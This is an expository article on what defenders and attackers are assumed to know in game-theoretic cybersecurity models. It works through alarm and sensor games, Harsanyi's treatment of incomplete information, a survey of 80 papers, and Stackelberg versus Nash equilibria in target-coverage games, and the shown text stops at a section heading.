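# Who Knows What in Security Games: The Information Assumed of Defenders and Attackers

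## The parts of a security game and what it means for a player to know them

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. A security game is played between a defender and one or more attackers of a system. Each side has possible actions and preferred outcomes, and the theorist works out how each should act, given that the other side is choosing too. Many papers reserve the name "security game" for a narrower model, the target-coverage game, in which a defender spreads limited resources over targets and an attacker picks what to hit. Tansu Alpcan and Tamer Başar applied game theory in 2003 to intrusion detection systems, which scan network or machine logs for suspicious activity, and a large literature has followed. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, classify 80 papers from this literature. They believe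 that practitioners hardly use the results, and they attribute much of this to what the models require the players to know.

The answer to a security game depends heavily on what the players know. Two defenders running the same network against the same intruder can have different best defences if only one of them can see the intruder's moves or knows what the intruder is after.

### The pieces of a game

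A game has a player set, the parties who make decisions. Usually there are two, a defender and an attacker, though *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) also counts ordinary users, whose carelessness can let an attacker in. Each player has an action set, which is everything it can do. A defender's might include patching a server, isolating a laptop and planting a honeypot (a fake machine that lures intruders). An attacker's action set is its capabilities, such as the vulnerabilities it can exploit. Each player also has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that is higher the more the player wants that outcome.

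Games that run over time also need a state and a history. The state is the current condition of the system, such as which machines the attacker controls. The history is the sequence of moves so far, such as a scan on Monday, a stolen password on Tuesday and a forced password reset on Wednesday.

Collins and colleagues present a very small game, from Alpcan and Başar's 2003 paper, that needs neither. The attacker either attacks or waits. At the same time, the defender's detection system either raises an alarm or stays silent. Each cell lists the defender's utility first and the attacker's second.

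| | Attack | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| No alarm | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

The defender loses 1 for every alarm, real or false, because someone has to investigate it. If an attack is missed, the defender loses 5 and the attacker gains 5. If an attack sets off the alarm, the attacker loses 1. These numbers have no unit. Collins and colleagues point out that a false alarm in this game is 20 percent as bad as a breach, and that nobody has given much of a reason for that ratio.

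A pure strategy in this game is a single action, such as "always raise the alarm". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, from which the player draws its action. A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest expected utility against a particular strategy of the other. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. With U_D and U_A as the expected utilities of defender and attacker, the pair (x*, y*) is a Nash equilibrium if U_D(x*, y*) ≥ U_D(x, y*) for every defender strategy x, and U_A(x*, y*) ≥ U_A(x*, y) for every attacker strategy y.

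No pair of pure strategies passes this test in the alarm game. If the defender always raises the alarm, the attacker prefers to wait. If the attacker waits, the defender prefers to save the cost of the alarm. If the defender stays silent, the attacker prefers to attack, and if the attacker attacks, the defender prefers to raise the alarm. So both players have to mix. The defender raises the alarm with probability p, and the attacker attacks with probability q.

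- The attacker gets 0 from waiting. From attacking it gets −1 with probability p and 5 with probability 1 − p, which comes to 5 − 6p. It is willing to mix only if the two are equal, so p = 5/6.
- The defender gets −1 from the alarm whatever the attacker does. From silence it gets −5q. It is willing to mix only if −5q = −1, so q = 1/5.

In equilibrium, the defender raises the alarm five times in six and the attacker attacks one time in five. The defender's expected utility is −1 and the attacker's is 0.

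In this game, each player's equilibrium probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. The defender's alarm rate of 5/6 comes from the attacker's prize of 5 and penalty of 1, and the attacker's attack rate of 1/5 comes from the defender's alarm cost of 1 and breach loss of 5. If the defender's breach loss rose from 5 to 10, the alarm rate would stay at 5/6 and the attack rate would fall to 1/10. If instead the attacker's prize fell from 5 to 2, the alarm rate would fall to 2/3 and the attack rate would stay at 1/5. Players often work out their own strategy entirely from the opponent's utilities, which Collins and colleagues call the most counterintuitive part of the calculation.

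### Knowing enough to play, and knowing enough to compute

Suppose an operator has watched the network for a year and thinks that an attack is under way about 30 percent of the time. Staying silent has an expected utility of −1.5 and raising the alarm has −1, so the operator should raise the alarm. The operator doesn't need to know why the attacker attacks or what it stands to gain. To play, a player needs to know only its own actions and utilities and have a belief about what the other side will do.

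Computing the equilibrium takes more knowledge. To calculate the figure 5/6 before there is any record of attacks to learn from, one must know the attacker's prize and penalty. Predicting the attack rate also requires the defender's costs, so the whole table is needed to compute the full equilibrium.

Economists have often been able to ignore the difference because they tend to use equilibrium to predict where self-interested players will settle after enough adjustment. No individual player has to compute it. Collins and colleagues argue that in security the use is prescriptive, because the defender is supposed to calculate an equilibrium strategy offline and then deploy it. They therefore count everything the calculation needs as player knowledge, which is fair given how these papers present their results. The predictive reading also has a weakness, because players may never settle. If the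 two sides of the alarm game take turns switching to a best response to the other's last move, they cycle through the four cells of the table forever.

Sometimes the two kinds of knowledge coincide. Collins and colleagues also give a version of the game in which the defender gets 0 from monitoring whatever the attacker does, and −5 or 0 from not monitoring. Monitoring is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as the alternative against everything the attacker might do. The defender can see this from its own utilities without knowing anything about the attacker. The difficulty returns as soon as monitoring itself lowers the defender's utility.

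Even in the original game, though, knowing the attacker's payoffs helps the defender less than one might expect. The defender can work out from its own payoffs alone that raising the alarm every time guarantees it −1, which is also its equilibrium utility. Constant alarm is still not an equilibrium, since the attacker would give up and the defender would then want to save the money. The attacker's payoffs become worth knowing once the defender can commit to an alarm rate that the attacker observes.

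### Not seeing a move

The information structure of a game specifies everything each player knows or observes each time it must act. Zhu writes the observation part as a function, o_i = g_i(s, a, θ, w), in which player i receives a partial or noisy reading of the state s, the moves a and the players' private characteristics θ, with noise w. Collins and colleagues instead define player i's knowledge, K_i, as a subset of everything there is to know about the game, which includes who is playing, the actions and utilities, the timing and order of moves, the state and the history.

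Two games can have the same players, actions and utilities and differ only in what the players know. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) varies what the attacker knows. The attacker is already inside a network, and the defender chooses which nodes to protect without knowing where the attacker is. In one scenario the attacker observes the protected nodes exactly before it moves, and in another it has to learn about them from the frequencies it has observed.

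A game has imperfect information if some player does not see some past move or the current state. The alarm game qualifies, because game theory treats simultaneous choices as one player moving first and the other not seeing the move. In larger models, both players can lack information. In *CyGym* (2025), a simulation framework for network attack and defence, the attacker starts with no knowledge of the network's structure or device configurations. After a successful compromise, the attacker knows the device is compromised but the defender does not.

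Theorists represent what a player knows with information sets. They draw the game as a tree, with a node for every situation in which somebody has to choose. An information set is a group of nodes that the player whose turn it is cannot tell apart. The player must therefore do the same thing at all of them, so a pure strategy is one action for each of the player's information sets.

Alpcan and Başar published an intrusion game with a sensor in 2004, and Hammar (2021) sets out its tree in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Intrusion Detection in Access Control Systems*. The attacker attacks or holds off. The sensor then gives an alert with probability 2/3 if there was an attack and 1/3 if there was none. The defender sees only whether there is an alert, and then defends or carries on. The defender's four possible situations form two information sets, one with an alert and one without, and each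 set includes one situation with an attack and one with no attack. The utilities follow, again with the defender's first.

| | Defender defends | Defender carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 5, −5 | −15, 10 |
| No attack, false alert | −10, 5 | 0, 0 |
| No attack, no alert | −5, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability 1/5, and the defender defends with probability 6/7 (0.86) after an alert and never without one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alert is genuine is then (1/5 × 2/3) / (1/5 × 2/3 + 4/5 × 1/3), or 1/3. This is the defender's belief at the "alert" information set. At that belief, defending and carrying on both have an expected payoff of −5, so the defender is willing to mix. With no alert, the belief falls to 1/9. Carrying on then has an expected payoff of about −1.7 and defending about −3.9, so the defender carries on.

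### Not knowing the game

The defender in the sensor game knows every number in the table and every probability in the tree but cannot see one move, so it has imperfect information. If a defender does not know what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, the game has incomplete information, meaning that some player does not know part of the game itself. The standard treatment of incomplete information comes from the economist John Harsanyi. His *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I* (1967) warned against confusing it with imperfect information, which concerns the moves players have made rather than the rules of the game.

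A game can have perfect information without complete information, or the reverse. If both sides can read a log of every move, but the defender cannot tell whether the intruder wants to steal data or wreck the system, the game has perfect but incomplete information.

Complete information, in its usual strong sense, also requires that the rules be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Suppose the defender learns the size of the attacker's prize from an intercepted message, and the attacker doesn't know about the interception. Both sides know the size of the prize, but it is not common knowledge, so the attacker will keep planning as if the defender had to guess it.

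Harsanyi thought the theory of incomplete information had made so little progress because players' beliefs about each other form an infinite regress. If player 1 does not know player 2's utilities, its choice depends on what it expects them to be. It also depends on what player 1 thinks player 2 expects player 1's utilities to be, then on what player 1 thinks player 2 thinks player 1 expects player 2's utilities to be, and so on. If these beliefs are written as probabilities, the analyst faces an endless series of probability distributions over probability distributions.

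His way out was to add a lottery at the start of the game. The construction has four steps.

1. Gather everything private about a player (its utilities, its resources, what it believes about the others) into one label, the player's type.
2. Let chance draw the types of all the players from a single joint probability distribution, the shared prior, which every player knows.
3. Tell each player its own type and nobody else's.
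4. Let each player work out its beliefs about the others by conditioning the shared prior on its own type.

The uncertainty about the rules is now uncertainty about a past move, the result of the lottery. The new game has complete but imperfect information, so ordinary methods apply to it. The conversion also removes the regress, because a player who knows the prior can calculate what each possible type of opponent believes, including about other players' beliefs, to any depth. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, showed that any Nash equilibrium of the converted game gives what he called a Bayesian equilibrium of the original one.

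For example, suppose the attacker in the alarm game is either a thief, who gains 5 from a successful attack, or a vandal, who gains 1. The defender's utilities and the attacker's penalty of 1 stay the same. The thief is willing to attack when the alarm rate is at most 5/6, and the vandal when it is at most 1/2. The defender is willing to mix only when the overall probability of an attack, across both types, is 1/5.

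If the two types are equally likely, the thief attacks with probability 2/5, the vandal never attacks, and the defender raises the alarm at the old rate of 5/6. If only one attacker in ten is a thief, the overall attack rate stays below 1/5 even when thieves attack every time. Vandals then attack one time in nine to make up the difference, and the alarm rate drops to 1/2. The recommended defence changes when the share of thieves crosses 1/5, so the defender in this game needs to know only whether the share is above or below 1/5.

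Types can also represent uncertainty about a player's capabilities. Harsanyi argues that a strategy the opponent lacks is equivalent to one the opponent has but would never use because its payoff is always extremely low. An attacker who may or may not have an exploit for an unpatched flaw can therefore be modeled as two types with the same set of actions, where using the exploit always gives one type an extremely low payoff. Zhu lists threat level, expertise and operational role among the things a type can encode in a security game.

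The defender can now compute an equilibrium without knowing the utilities of the attacker it faces, but it must still know the possible attackers, the utilities of each and the probability of meeting each. It must also assume that the attacker uses the same probabilities. That assumption can fail. A defender who takes its probabilities from an industry threat report and an attacker who has never read the report have no obvious reason to agree on them. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, distinguished consistent games, in which all players' beliefs derive from a single, essentially unique prior, from inconsistent games, in which no such prior exists. He credited Reinhard Selten with a variant that still works for inconsistent games by treating every possible type as a separate player.

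## What eighty published cybersecurity models assume

Harsanyi's method lets a modeller drop the assumption that the defender knows what the attacker wants, but most people who write game-theoretic models of cybersecurity still make it, often without saying so. The fullest evidence comes from a survey by Collins, Xu and Brown, which recorded what each of 80 papers requires the defender and the attacker to know.

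Collins and colleagues posted the survey in January 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The first version (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024, *SoK*) covers 81 papers, and the revision covers 80.

### How the survey chose its papers

Collins and colleagues found the papers on Google Scholar by searching for six phrases ending in "game". Five named a topic (persistent threats, moving target defence, honeypots, information sharing or intrusion detection), and the sixth was "stealthy game". They searched for each phrase twice and read the top 20 results each time. One search was for recent work, and they took every suitable paper from 2017 to 2022. The other was for influential work of any date, and they took only the five most cited suitable papers.

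To qualify, a paper had to appear in a reputable English-language venue, address a cybersecurity problem with a game-theoretic model, and reach a solution with some meaning for security. For technical papers, "reputable" meant a Google Scholar h5-index of at least 25, which requires at least 25 articles from the past five years with 25 or more citations each. Collins and colleagues found 147 papers, then removed duplicates and papers outside their scope. They left out privacy because they thought it deserved its own survey.

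The papers cover four applications:

- Intrusion detection, where the defender decides when to raise an alarm or where to place detectors.
- Advanced persistent threats, meaning well-resourced attackers who pick specific targets and work in stages, usually in hiding.
- Moving target defence, where the defender keeps changing the system's configuration to confuse attackers. Collins and colleagues count honeypots here.
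- Threat-information sharing, where firms decide whether to tell each other what they know about attacks.

These choices limit what the survey can show. A paper from before 2017 could enter only through the influential search, so at most 30 of the papers are that old. None of the six phrases is aimed at target-coverage games, so those games appear only where they overlap with one of the four applications. The players in the information-sharing models are firms that might cooperate, so knowing the other player is much easier there than when the other player is an attacker.

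### Three levels of knowledge

Collins and colleagues sort most of what a player can know into three levels.

| Level | What a player may know |
| --- | --- |
| Current moment | The current action (a), the current state (s), the history of actions (h) |
| Game instance | The player set (N), the action set (A) and the utility functions (U) of the game that is really under way |
| Game space | The player sets (𝒩), action sets (𝒜) and utility functions (𝒰) that the game might have |

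The last three of the twelve elements are the set of times at which somebody can move (T), the rule that gives the players who may move at each time (R), and the set of possible states (S). R(t) = N means that everyone moves at once. A player's knowledge is the subset of the twelve elements that it has.

Collins and colleagues added the game space themselves, and they justify it with the example of a defender under constant attack from many internet addresses. One attacker can control many addresses, so the defender cannot tell whether it faces one opponent or several. If the defender is player 1, the possible sets of players might be 𝒩 = {{1,2}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,3,4}}, and the defender knows 𝒩 but not N. Similarly, 𝒜 can contain several possible sets of vulnerabilities that the attacker knows how to exploit, and 𝒰 several possible sets of aims.

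A defender who knows the game space 𝒰 knows less than one who knows Harsanyi's prior, because the space has no probabilities attached. In the alarm game whose attacker is either a thief or a vandal, 𝒰 has two members. A defender who knows only 𝒰 can work out the equilibrium alarm rate against each type of attacker, but cannot choose between the two rates without some idea of how common thieves are. Collins and colleagues want the defender to narrow the space by watching its attackers over time, but leave the method to future work.

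The true game also has to be in the space of games the players consider. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis on automated defence, points out that even in Bayesian and partially observed games, all players share the same model of how the game works and differ only in the information they have received. The thesis allows players to be wrong about the game's structure and to disagree about its form, so one might describe the situation with a single number and another with a long vector. Its solution concept is the Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player does best according to whichever of its candidate models most closely fits its observations, and none of those models has to be correct.

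### The six columns

For each paper, the survey's main table has six columns about knowledge. Most cells hold a pair of marks, one for the defender and one for the attacker. Collins and colleagues explain the marks from the defender's side:

- Action (a): the defender observes the attacker's action.
- State or history (s ∪ h): the defender observes the current state or the history of actions.
- Player set (N): the defender knows all the players.
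- Action set (A): the defender can measure all the capabilities of all the attackers.
- Own utility (U_i): the defender knows its own utility function.
- Other's utility (U_−i): the defender knows the attacker's utility function.

A cross followed by a tick in the last column means that only the attacker in that game knows what the other side wants.

Collins and colleagues reduce the twelve elements to six columns. They drop the timescale because the literature does not discuss what it means for security. They also drop five elements that they say every paper assumes the players know: the three game-space elements, the order of play and the set of possible states. They then merge state with history and split utility in two. According to the survey, most papers never model the game space, which is consistent with assuming that players know it only if the space usually has one member. For example,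 if the only possible player set is {1,2}, then a player who knows 𝒩 also knows N.

The survey's columns make finer distinctions where other authors use a single yes or no. Zhu sorts security games by whether they are static or dynamic and by whether information is complete. Complete information covers four of the survey's columns (the player set, the action set and both utility columns), and the other two concern perfect information. The columns therefore separate a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aims from one who doesn't know the attacker's tools, even though both have incomplete information.

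### What the models require

Collins and colleagues also count the papers by type of model. The table gives their counts and, in the last two columns, what a defender typically has to know to compute the equilibrium. All nine types require the defender to know the player set and the action sets, and none requires it to observe the attacker's current action.

| Type of model | Intrusion detection | Persistent threats | Moving target | Information sharing | Total | State or history | Utility functions |
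| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal form (one simultaneous choice) | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 18 | Not in the model | Needed |
| Bayesian (players have private types) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 12 | History needed | Only the possible ones |
| Stochastic (the state changes, partly by chance) | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 12 | State needed | Needed |
| FlipIt (rivals secretly seize a resource) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 | State not needed | Needed |
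| Differential (play in continuous time) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 11 | State needed | Needed |
| Stackelberg (one side commits, the other responds) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | Not in the model | Needed |
| Evolutionary (populations of strategies compete) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Not in the model | Needed |
| Coalitional (players form groups) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Not in the model | Needed |
| Gestalt (several games in a chain) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Not in the model | Needed |
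| Total | 15 | 26 | 27 | 11 | 79 | | |

Nearly all the models assume that both sides know who the players are and what actions they can take, and all 41 papers on intrusion detection and persistent threats do so. Knowing the players is usually trivial, since 76 percent of the surveyed models have only two. Knowing the actions is a much stronger assumption, because some of the worst security problems come from actions that nobody anticipated. *Game Theoretical Modelling of Network/Cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) makes this point and notes that a Nash equilibrium presumes every possible move is common knowledge. If an attacker has an exploit that the defender has never heard of, the defender's version of the game leaves out one of the attacker's actions.

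Knowledge of utilities is less common, but each side still knows the other's utility function in 31 of the same 41 papers. The survey lists nine Bayesian models in those two applications, close to the number of remaining papers, ten. Bayesian models are the only type in the summary that doesn't require the defender to know the attacker's exact utilities, and they make up 12 of the 79 models.

Collins and colleagues also list knowledge of the current state among the common assumptions, but by their own counts it holds for under a third of all the models. Most of the types they distinguish have no state, and only the 34 stochastic, differential and FlipIt models do. The 23 stochastic and differential models typically require the defender to know the state, but the 11 FlipIt models do not. The assumption therefore holds for about two thirds of the models that have a state.

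The survey found that no model in the literature explicitly states all the elements of each player's knowledge. Collins and colleagues call this ironic, since a defender would have to measure those elements to use the model. But earlier papers could hardly have passed this test. The game-space level was new, so an author writing in 2018 had no reason to list 𝒩, 𝒜 and 𝒰, and a one-shot game has no history to describe.

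The criticism of the field's habits doesn't depend on that count. By convention, authors define a game by its players, actions and utilities, (N, A, U), and leave the rest to the surrounding text. Readers have to work out who sees what, and when, from the equilibrium, which can take a good deal of expertise. Collins and colleagues compared their work with seven earlier surveys and judged that four treated modelling assumptions to some extent and none thoroughly.

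### What a tick means

A tick in the main table stands for something the player *needs* to know according to the caption, but something the player *does* know according to the text. The wording also varies in the column explanations, where the defender "observes" one thing, "knows" another and "can measure" a third.

These definitions mostly agree for a defender who calculates an equilibrium in advance. They differ for the attacker in a Stackelberg game, where the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker sees it before acting. For example, if the defender in the alarm game announces its alarm rate, the attacker attacks when the rate is below 5/6, and it needs to know only the rate and its own payoffs to decide.

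Whether the attacker gets a tick for knowing the defender's utility function depends on what a tick means. If it means the attacker needs the function to play, there is no tick. If it means the attacker needs the function to compute the equilibrium, there is a tick, because the rate the defender will choose to announce depends on how much the defender loses from alarms and breaches. If it means the attacker knows the function, the answer depends on the modeller's assumptions. The summary by model type avoids this problem by covering only the defender.

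The action column has a deeper version of the same problem. In many models of moving target defence, the attacker observes how often the defender uses each configuration but not which one is running now, so it knows the defender's mixed strategy but not the defender's current action. None of the survey's twelve elements is a strategy, even though the defender's strategy is the one thing a Stackelberg attacker must observe.

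Ticks and crosses also cannot record partial knowledge. In Alpcan and Başar's sensor game, the defender's only evidence of an attack is an unreliable alert. A tick for observing the attacker's action would overstate what the defender knows, and a cross would understate it. Collins and colleagues call for more models with noisy evidence, but under their coding such a model would get the same mark as one with perfect observation or one with none.

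The summary also hides some variation within each type, because it lists only typical requirements. For example, it treats the state as something a defender in a stochastic game must know. But the stochastic games that Collins and colleagues cite include a 2019 paper by Karel Horák and others on placing honeypots, which uses a partially observable game whose players do not fully see the state. The note on Bayesian models also mistakenly describes their uncertainty as most often about the action set. According to the main text, it is usually about the utility function, which agrees with the marks in the table.

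### Checking the arithmetic

Collins and colleagues write that the five most popular types (normal form, Bayesian, differential, FlipIt and stochastic) make up 74 percent of the models, but the counts in their summary add up to 64 of 79 models (18 + 12 + 11 + 11 + 12), or 81 percent.

The cause is probably a difference in labels. The first version's paper-by-paper table labels four papers "extensive" (games in which players move one at a time) and two "signal" (signalling games, a kind of Bayesian game in which one player sends a message that the other must interpret). The summary has no row for either label. Its totals match the table if it counts the four extensive games as stochastic, counts one signalling game as Bayesian and omits the other, which would explain why it adds up to 79 papers instead of 80. Without the five relabelled papers, 59 models remain, or 74 percent of the 80.

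Either percentage supports the survey's point that most authors use a standard model and rename its parts. The discrepancy matters more to anyone quoting the count for a single type. For instance, the number of stochastic games is 12 or 8, depending on how the extensive games are classified.

### Other reviews and later models

Reviews that searched differently found different mixtures of models. *Recent Developments in Game-Theory Approaches* (2023) covers 48 journal articles on advanced persistent threats from 2017 to 2022, the same years that the survey by Collins and colleagues searched for recent work. About 29 percent of the articles use Bayesian games and about 23 percent use stochastic games. In the survey, the shares for persistent threats are 23 percent (6 of 26) for Bayesian games, 4 percent (1 of 26) for stochastic games and 38 percent for FlipIt. One of the survey's six search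 phrases was "stealthy game", which probably favoured FlipIt, a model of stealthy takeover.

The 2023 review treats incomplete information as normal for persistent threats. By its count, Markov and signalling games make up about 25 percent of the articles. Since signalling games are Bayesian, the true share of models with incomplete information is probably above 29 percent. It is therefore fair to call Bayesian models the exception across all 80 papers, but less so for persistent threats.

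Reviewers also disagree about what a given type of model assumes. Galinkin's *Information Security Games* (2021) sorts twelve papers by whether information is complete and whether it is perfect. Eight of the twelve have complete information. It classifies all five stochastic games as having imperfect information, mainly because no player can be sure what effect an action will have. Collins and colleagues instead treat the players of a stochastic game as knowing the state, which is closer to the usual definition. Information is imperfect only when a player doesn't know the present state or past moves, so uncertainty about what the network will look like after the next move doesn't make it imperfect.

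The preference for complete information extends beyond cybersecurity. *A review of attacker-defender games* (2024) covers 127 journal articles from the previous 15 years, on subjects including terrorism. Most assume complete information, perfect rationality and neutrality towards risk. These assumptions make models easier to solve, which helps to explain their popularity. Most of the articles reach closed-form solutions, meaning explicit formulas. Relaxing the standard assumptions requires new ones about how to represent uncertainty, and some of the resulting models are too hard to solve.

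The survey includes nothing published after 2022, and later work varies in how it treats information. *Analysis of Complex Network Attack and Defense Game Strategies*, from October 2025, still criticises a group of earlier network studies for relying on complete information when defenders can hide or falsify what attackers see. Other recent work is more careful. *CyGym*, the simulation framework in which only the attacker knows which devices it has compromised, is explicitly a partially observable stochastic game. In the survey's state column, the defender would get a cross and the attacker something between a tick and a cross, because the attacker also sees only part of the network. Both sides choose at the same time in each step, so neither sees the other's current action.

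*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* varies what the attacker knows about the protected nodes. The attacker has exact knowledge in one version and none in another. In a third, it forms a probabilistic belief about the protection from its reconnaissance, and the defender is unsure which belief that is. The six columns can record the first two versions but not the third.

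Galinkin et al. (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, try to make their assumptions as explicit as possible. They focus on what the defender believes the attacker knows, an assumption missing from the survey's list, and study how this prior belief, which does not depend on what happens in the game, affects what an automated defender learns to do.

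## Does the attacker see the defender's strategy?

An intruder who watches a company for a month may learn how often its security team inspects the servers, but not whether it will do so tonight. The inspection rate is a mixed strategy, and the team's choice tonight is an action drawn from it. An attacker may see the mixed strategy, the action, or neither.

If the attacker sees the probabilities, the defender can commit. To commit to a strategy is to fix it before the other player acts, in a way that the other player can observe and rely on. The usual solution of such a Stackelberg game is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which has three conditions:

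- Whatever mixed strategy the defender commits to, the attacker plays a best response to it.
- If several responses are equally good for the attacker, it chooses the one that is best for the defender.
- The defender commits to the mixed strategy that gives it the highest expected utility, given how the attacker will respond.

Breaking ties in the defender's favour is mostly a convenience, because the defender can generally shift its probabilities very slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers the response the defender wants.

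### The alarm game with a watching attacker

In the alarm game, the three assumptions about what the attacker sees give these results:

| What the attacker sees | Defender's best strategy | Attacker's behaviour | Defender's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Alarm with probability 5/6 | Attacks one time in five | −1 |
| The probabilities | Alarm with probability 5/6 | Waits | −5/6 |
| The draw | Always alarm | Waits | −1 |

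Suppose the defender commits to an alarm rate p, and the attacker sees it. At p = 5/6 the attacker is indifferent, as before, and by the tie-breaking rule it waits. The defender then loses 1 on an alarm five times in six and never suffers a breach. At any lower rate the attacker attacks, and the defender gets −5 + 4p, which is worse than −5/3. At any higher rate the defender loses more on alarms it does not need.

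If the attacker can see whether the alarm is on before it moves, it attacks whenever the alarm is off. The defender then loses 5 when the alarm is off and 1 when it is on, so randomising does not help.

The defender uses the same alarm rate whether the attacker sees nothing or sees the probabilities. It gains 1/6 from being watched because the attacker stops attacking. In the Nash equilibrium the attacker has to attack one time in five, since otherwise the defender would have no reason to use alarms. A committed defender uses them anyway. On any particular night it would do better to stay silent, knowing that the attacker is waiting, so the gain depends on the defender keeping to its alarm rate. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives the standard reason for thinking it can. The defender has to act every day, while the attacker can watch for a long time before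 acting, so the defender can build a reputation for playing particular probabilities.

### Who needs to know whose utilities

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) compares Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in target-coverage games, including what each side has to know. A defender who commits to a strategy must know the attacker's utilities to predict its response. The attacker then needs only its own utilities and the defender's coverage probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker doesn't see those probabilities and needs the defender's utilities to work them out.

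In the alarm game, the right attack rate for an attacker who can't see the defender's strategy depends on how much the defender loses from a breach, which few intruders could estimate. Korzhyk and colleagues think the Nash model's assumption that the attacker knows the defender's utilities is much harder to justify in practice, and suggest that this may be why the systems deployed at airports use the Stackelberg model. The defender needs to know the attacker's utilities under either model.

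### Target-coverage games with one attack

In the alarm game a defender who is unsure whether anyone is watching can use 5/6 and be right both times. Other games are less kind. Korzhyk and colleagues give this one, with the row player's utility first:

| | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player's best strategy depends on whether the column player can observe it. The row player always gets 1 more from a than from b, so if the column player can't observe the strategy, the row player plays a, the column player answers with c, and the row player gets 1. If the column player sees the row player commit to playing a and b half the time each, the column player is willing to play d, and the row player gets 2.5.

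They asked when a defender in a target-coverage game can avoid this problem. In their version, the defender assigns each resource, such as a guard, to a schedule, which is a set of targets that one resource can cover together. The attacker picks one target. Each player's utility depends only on which target is attacked and whether the defender is covering it, and coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

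If every subset of a schedule is itself a schedule, then every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy, meaning one that the defender plays in some Nash equilibrium. The condition means that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover just some of them. It always holds if each guard covers one target at a time, as with police checkpoints on airport roads. Air marshals don't meet it, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back.

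The proof first shows that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff, reducing it to E*. This is a familiar fact about zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Target-coverage games are not generally zero-sum, but each has a zero-sum counterpart with the same Nash strategies for the defender and rescaled probabilities for the attacker.

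Suppose some Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than E*. The defender could instead take a strategy that holds the attacker to E* and reduce its coverage of the targets the attacker prefers under the original strategy, until they are only just more attractive than the others. The attacker would still choose one of those targets, and each would have more coverage than it did originally. The defender would be better off, so the original strategy was not optimal. Reducing coverage this way requires the subset condition, because the defender must be able to drop one target from a schedule and keep the rest.

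Korzhyk and colleagues also constructed a game in which the condition fails. One guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together.

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Target 1 works like a honeypot, since the defender gains from an attack on it. If the attacker sees the probabilities, the defender covers each pair half the time. Targets 1 and 2 are then both worth 3.5 to the attacker. It attacks target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker sees nothing, the defender has no reason to cover targets 3 and 4, because the attacker would never attack them. The defender always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2.

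If the guard could also cover target 2 alone, the defender would cover target 2 all the time and target 1 two thirds of the time, which is both a Stackelberg strategy and a Nash strategy. A watching attacker then hits target 1, giving the defender about 9.67, while an attacker who sees nothing hits target 2, giving the defender −2. So the theorem determines what the defender should do, but the defender's payoff can still depend heavily on whether the attacker is watching. The theorem also assumes that an attacker who sees nothing plays its part of some equilibrium.

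Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often the strategies differ when the condition fails by generating 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each of many settings. They drew the payoffs from the whole numbers between −10 and 10, computed a Stackelberg strategy for the defender, and checked whether any behaviour by the attacker would make it part of a Nash equilibrium. With one attack, fewer than 6 percent of the games in a setting generally failed the check, and the share fell to zero as they added more schedules. This is encouraging for air marshals, whose schedules are short and numerous. But they counted only how often the strategies differed and did not measure how much the defender lost as a result, which was 11.5 in the game above.

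### Several attacks at once

With two or three simultaneous attacks, Korzhyk and colleagues found many more disagreements, across a wide range of settings and even when the subset condition held. In one of their examples, a single guard can cover any one of three targets, and the attacker hits two.

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
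| 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

An attack on target 1 is very bad for the defender whether or not the guard is there. If the attacker sees the coverage probabilities, the defender covers target 1 two thirds of the time to deter an attack there, and covers each of the others one sixth of the time. The attacker hits targets 2 and 3, and the defender gets −5. If the attacker can't see them, coverage can't deter an attack on target 1 and does little to reduce the damage from one, so the defender leaves target 1 uncovered and splits the guard between the other two. The attacker always hits target 1 and one of the others, and the defender gets −12.5.

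Whether the attacker sees the defender's strategy matters more for computer networks than for airports. The defender can largely ignore the question if there is only one attack, but that assumption often fails for networks, where an intruder can send the same malicious email to hundreds of employees with almost no extra effort.

### When the defender can't tell whether anyone is watching

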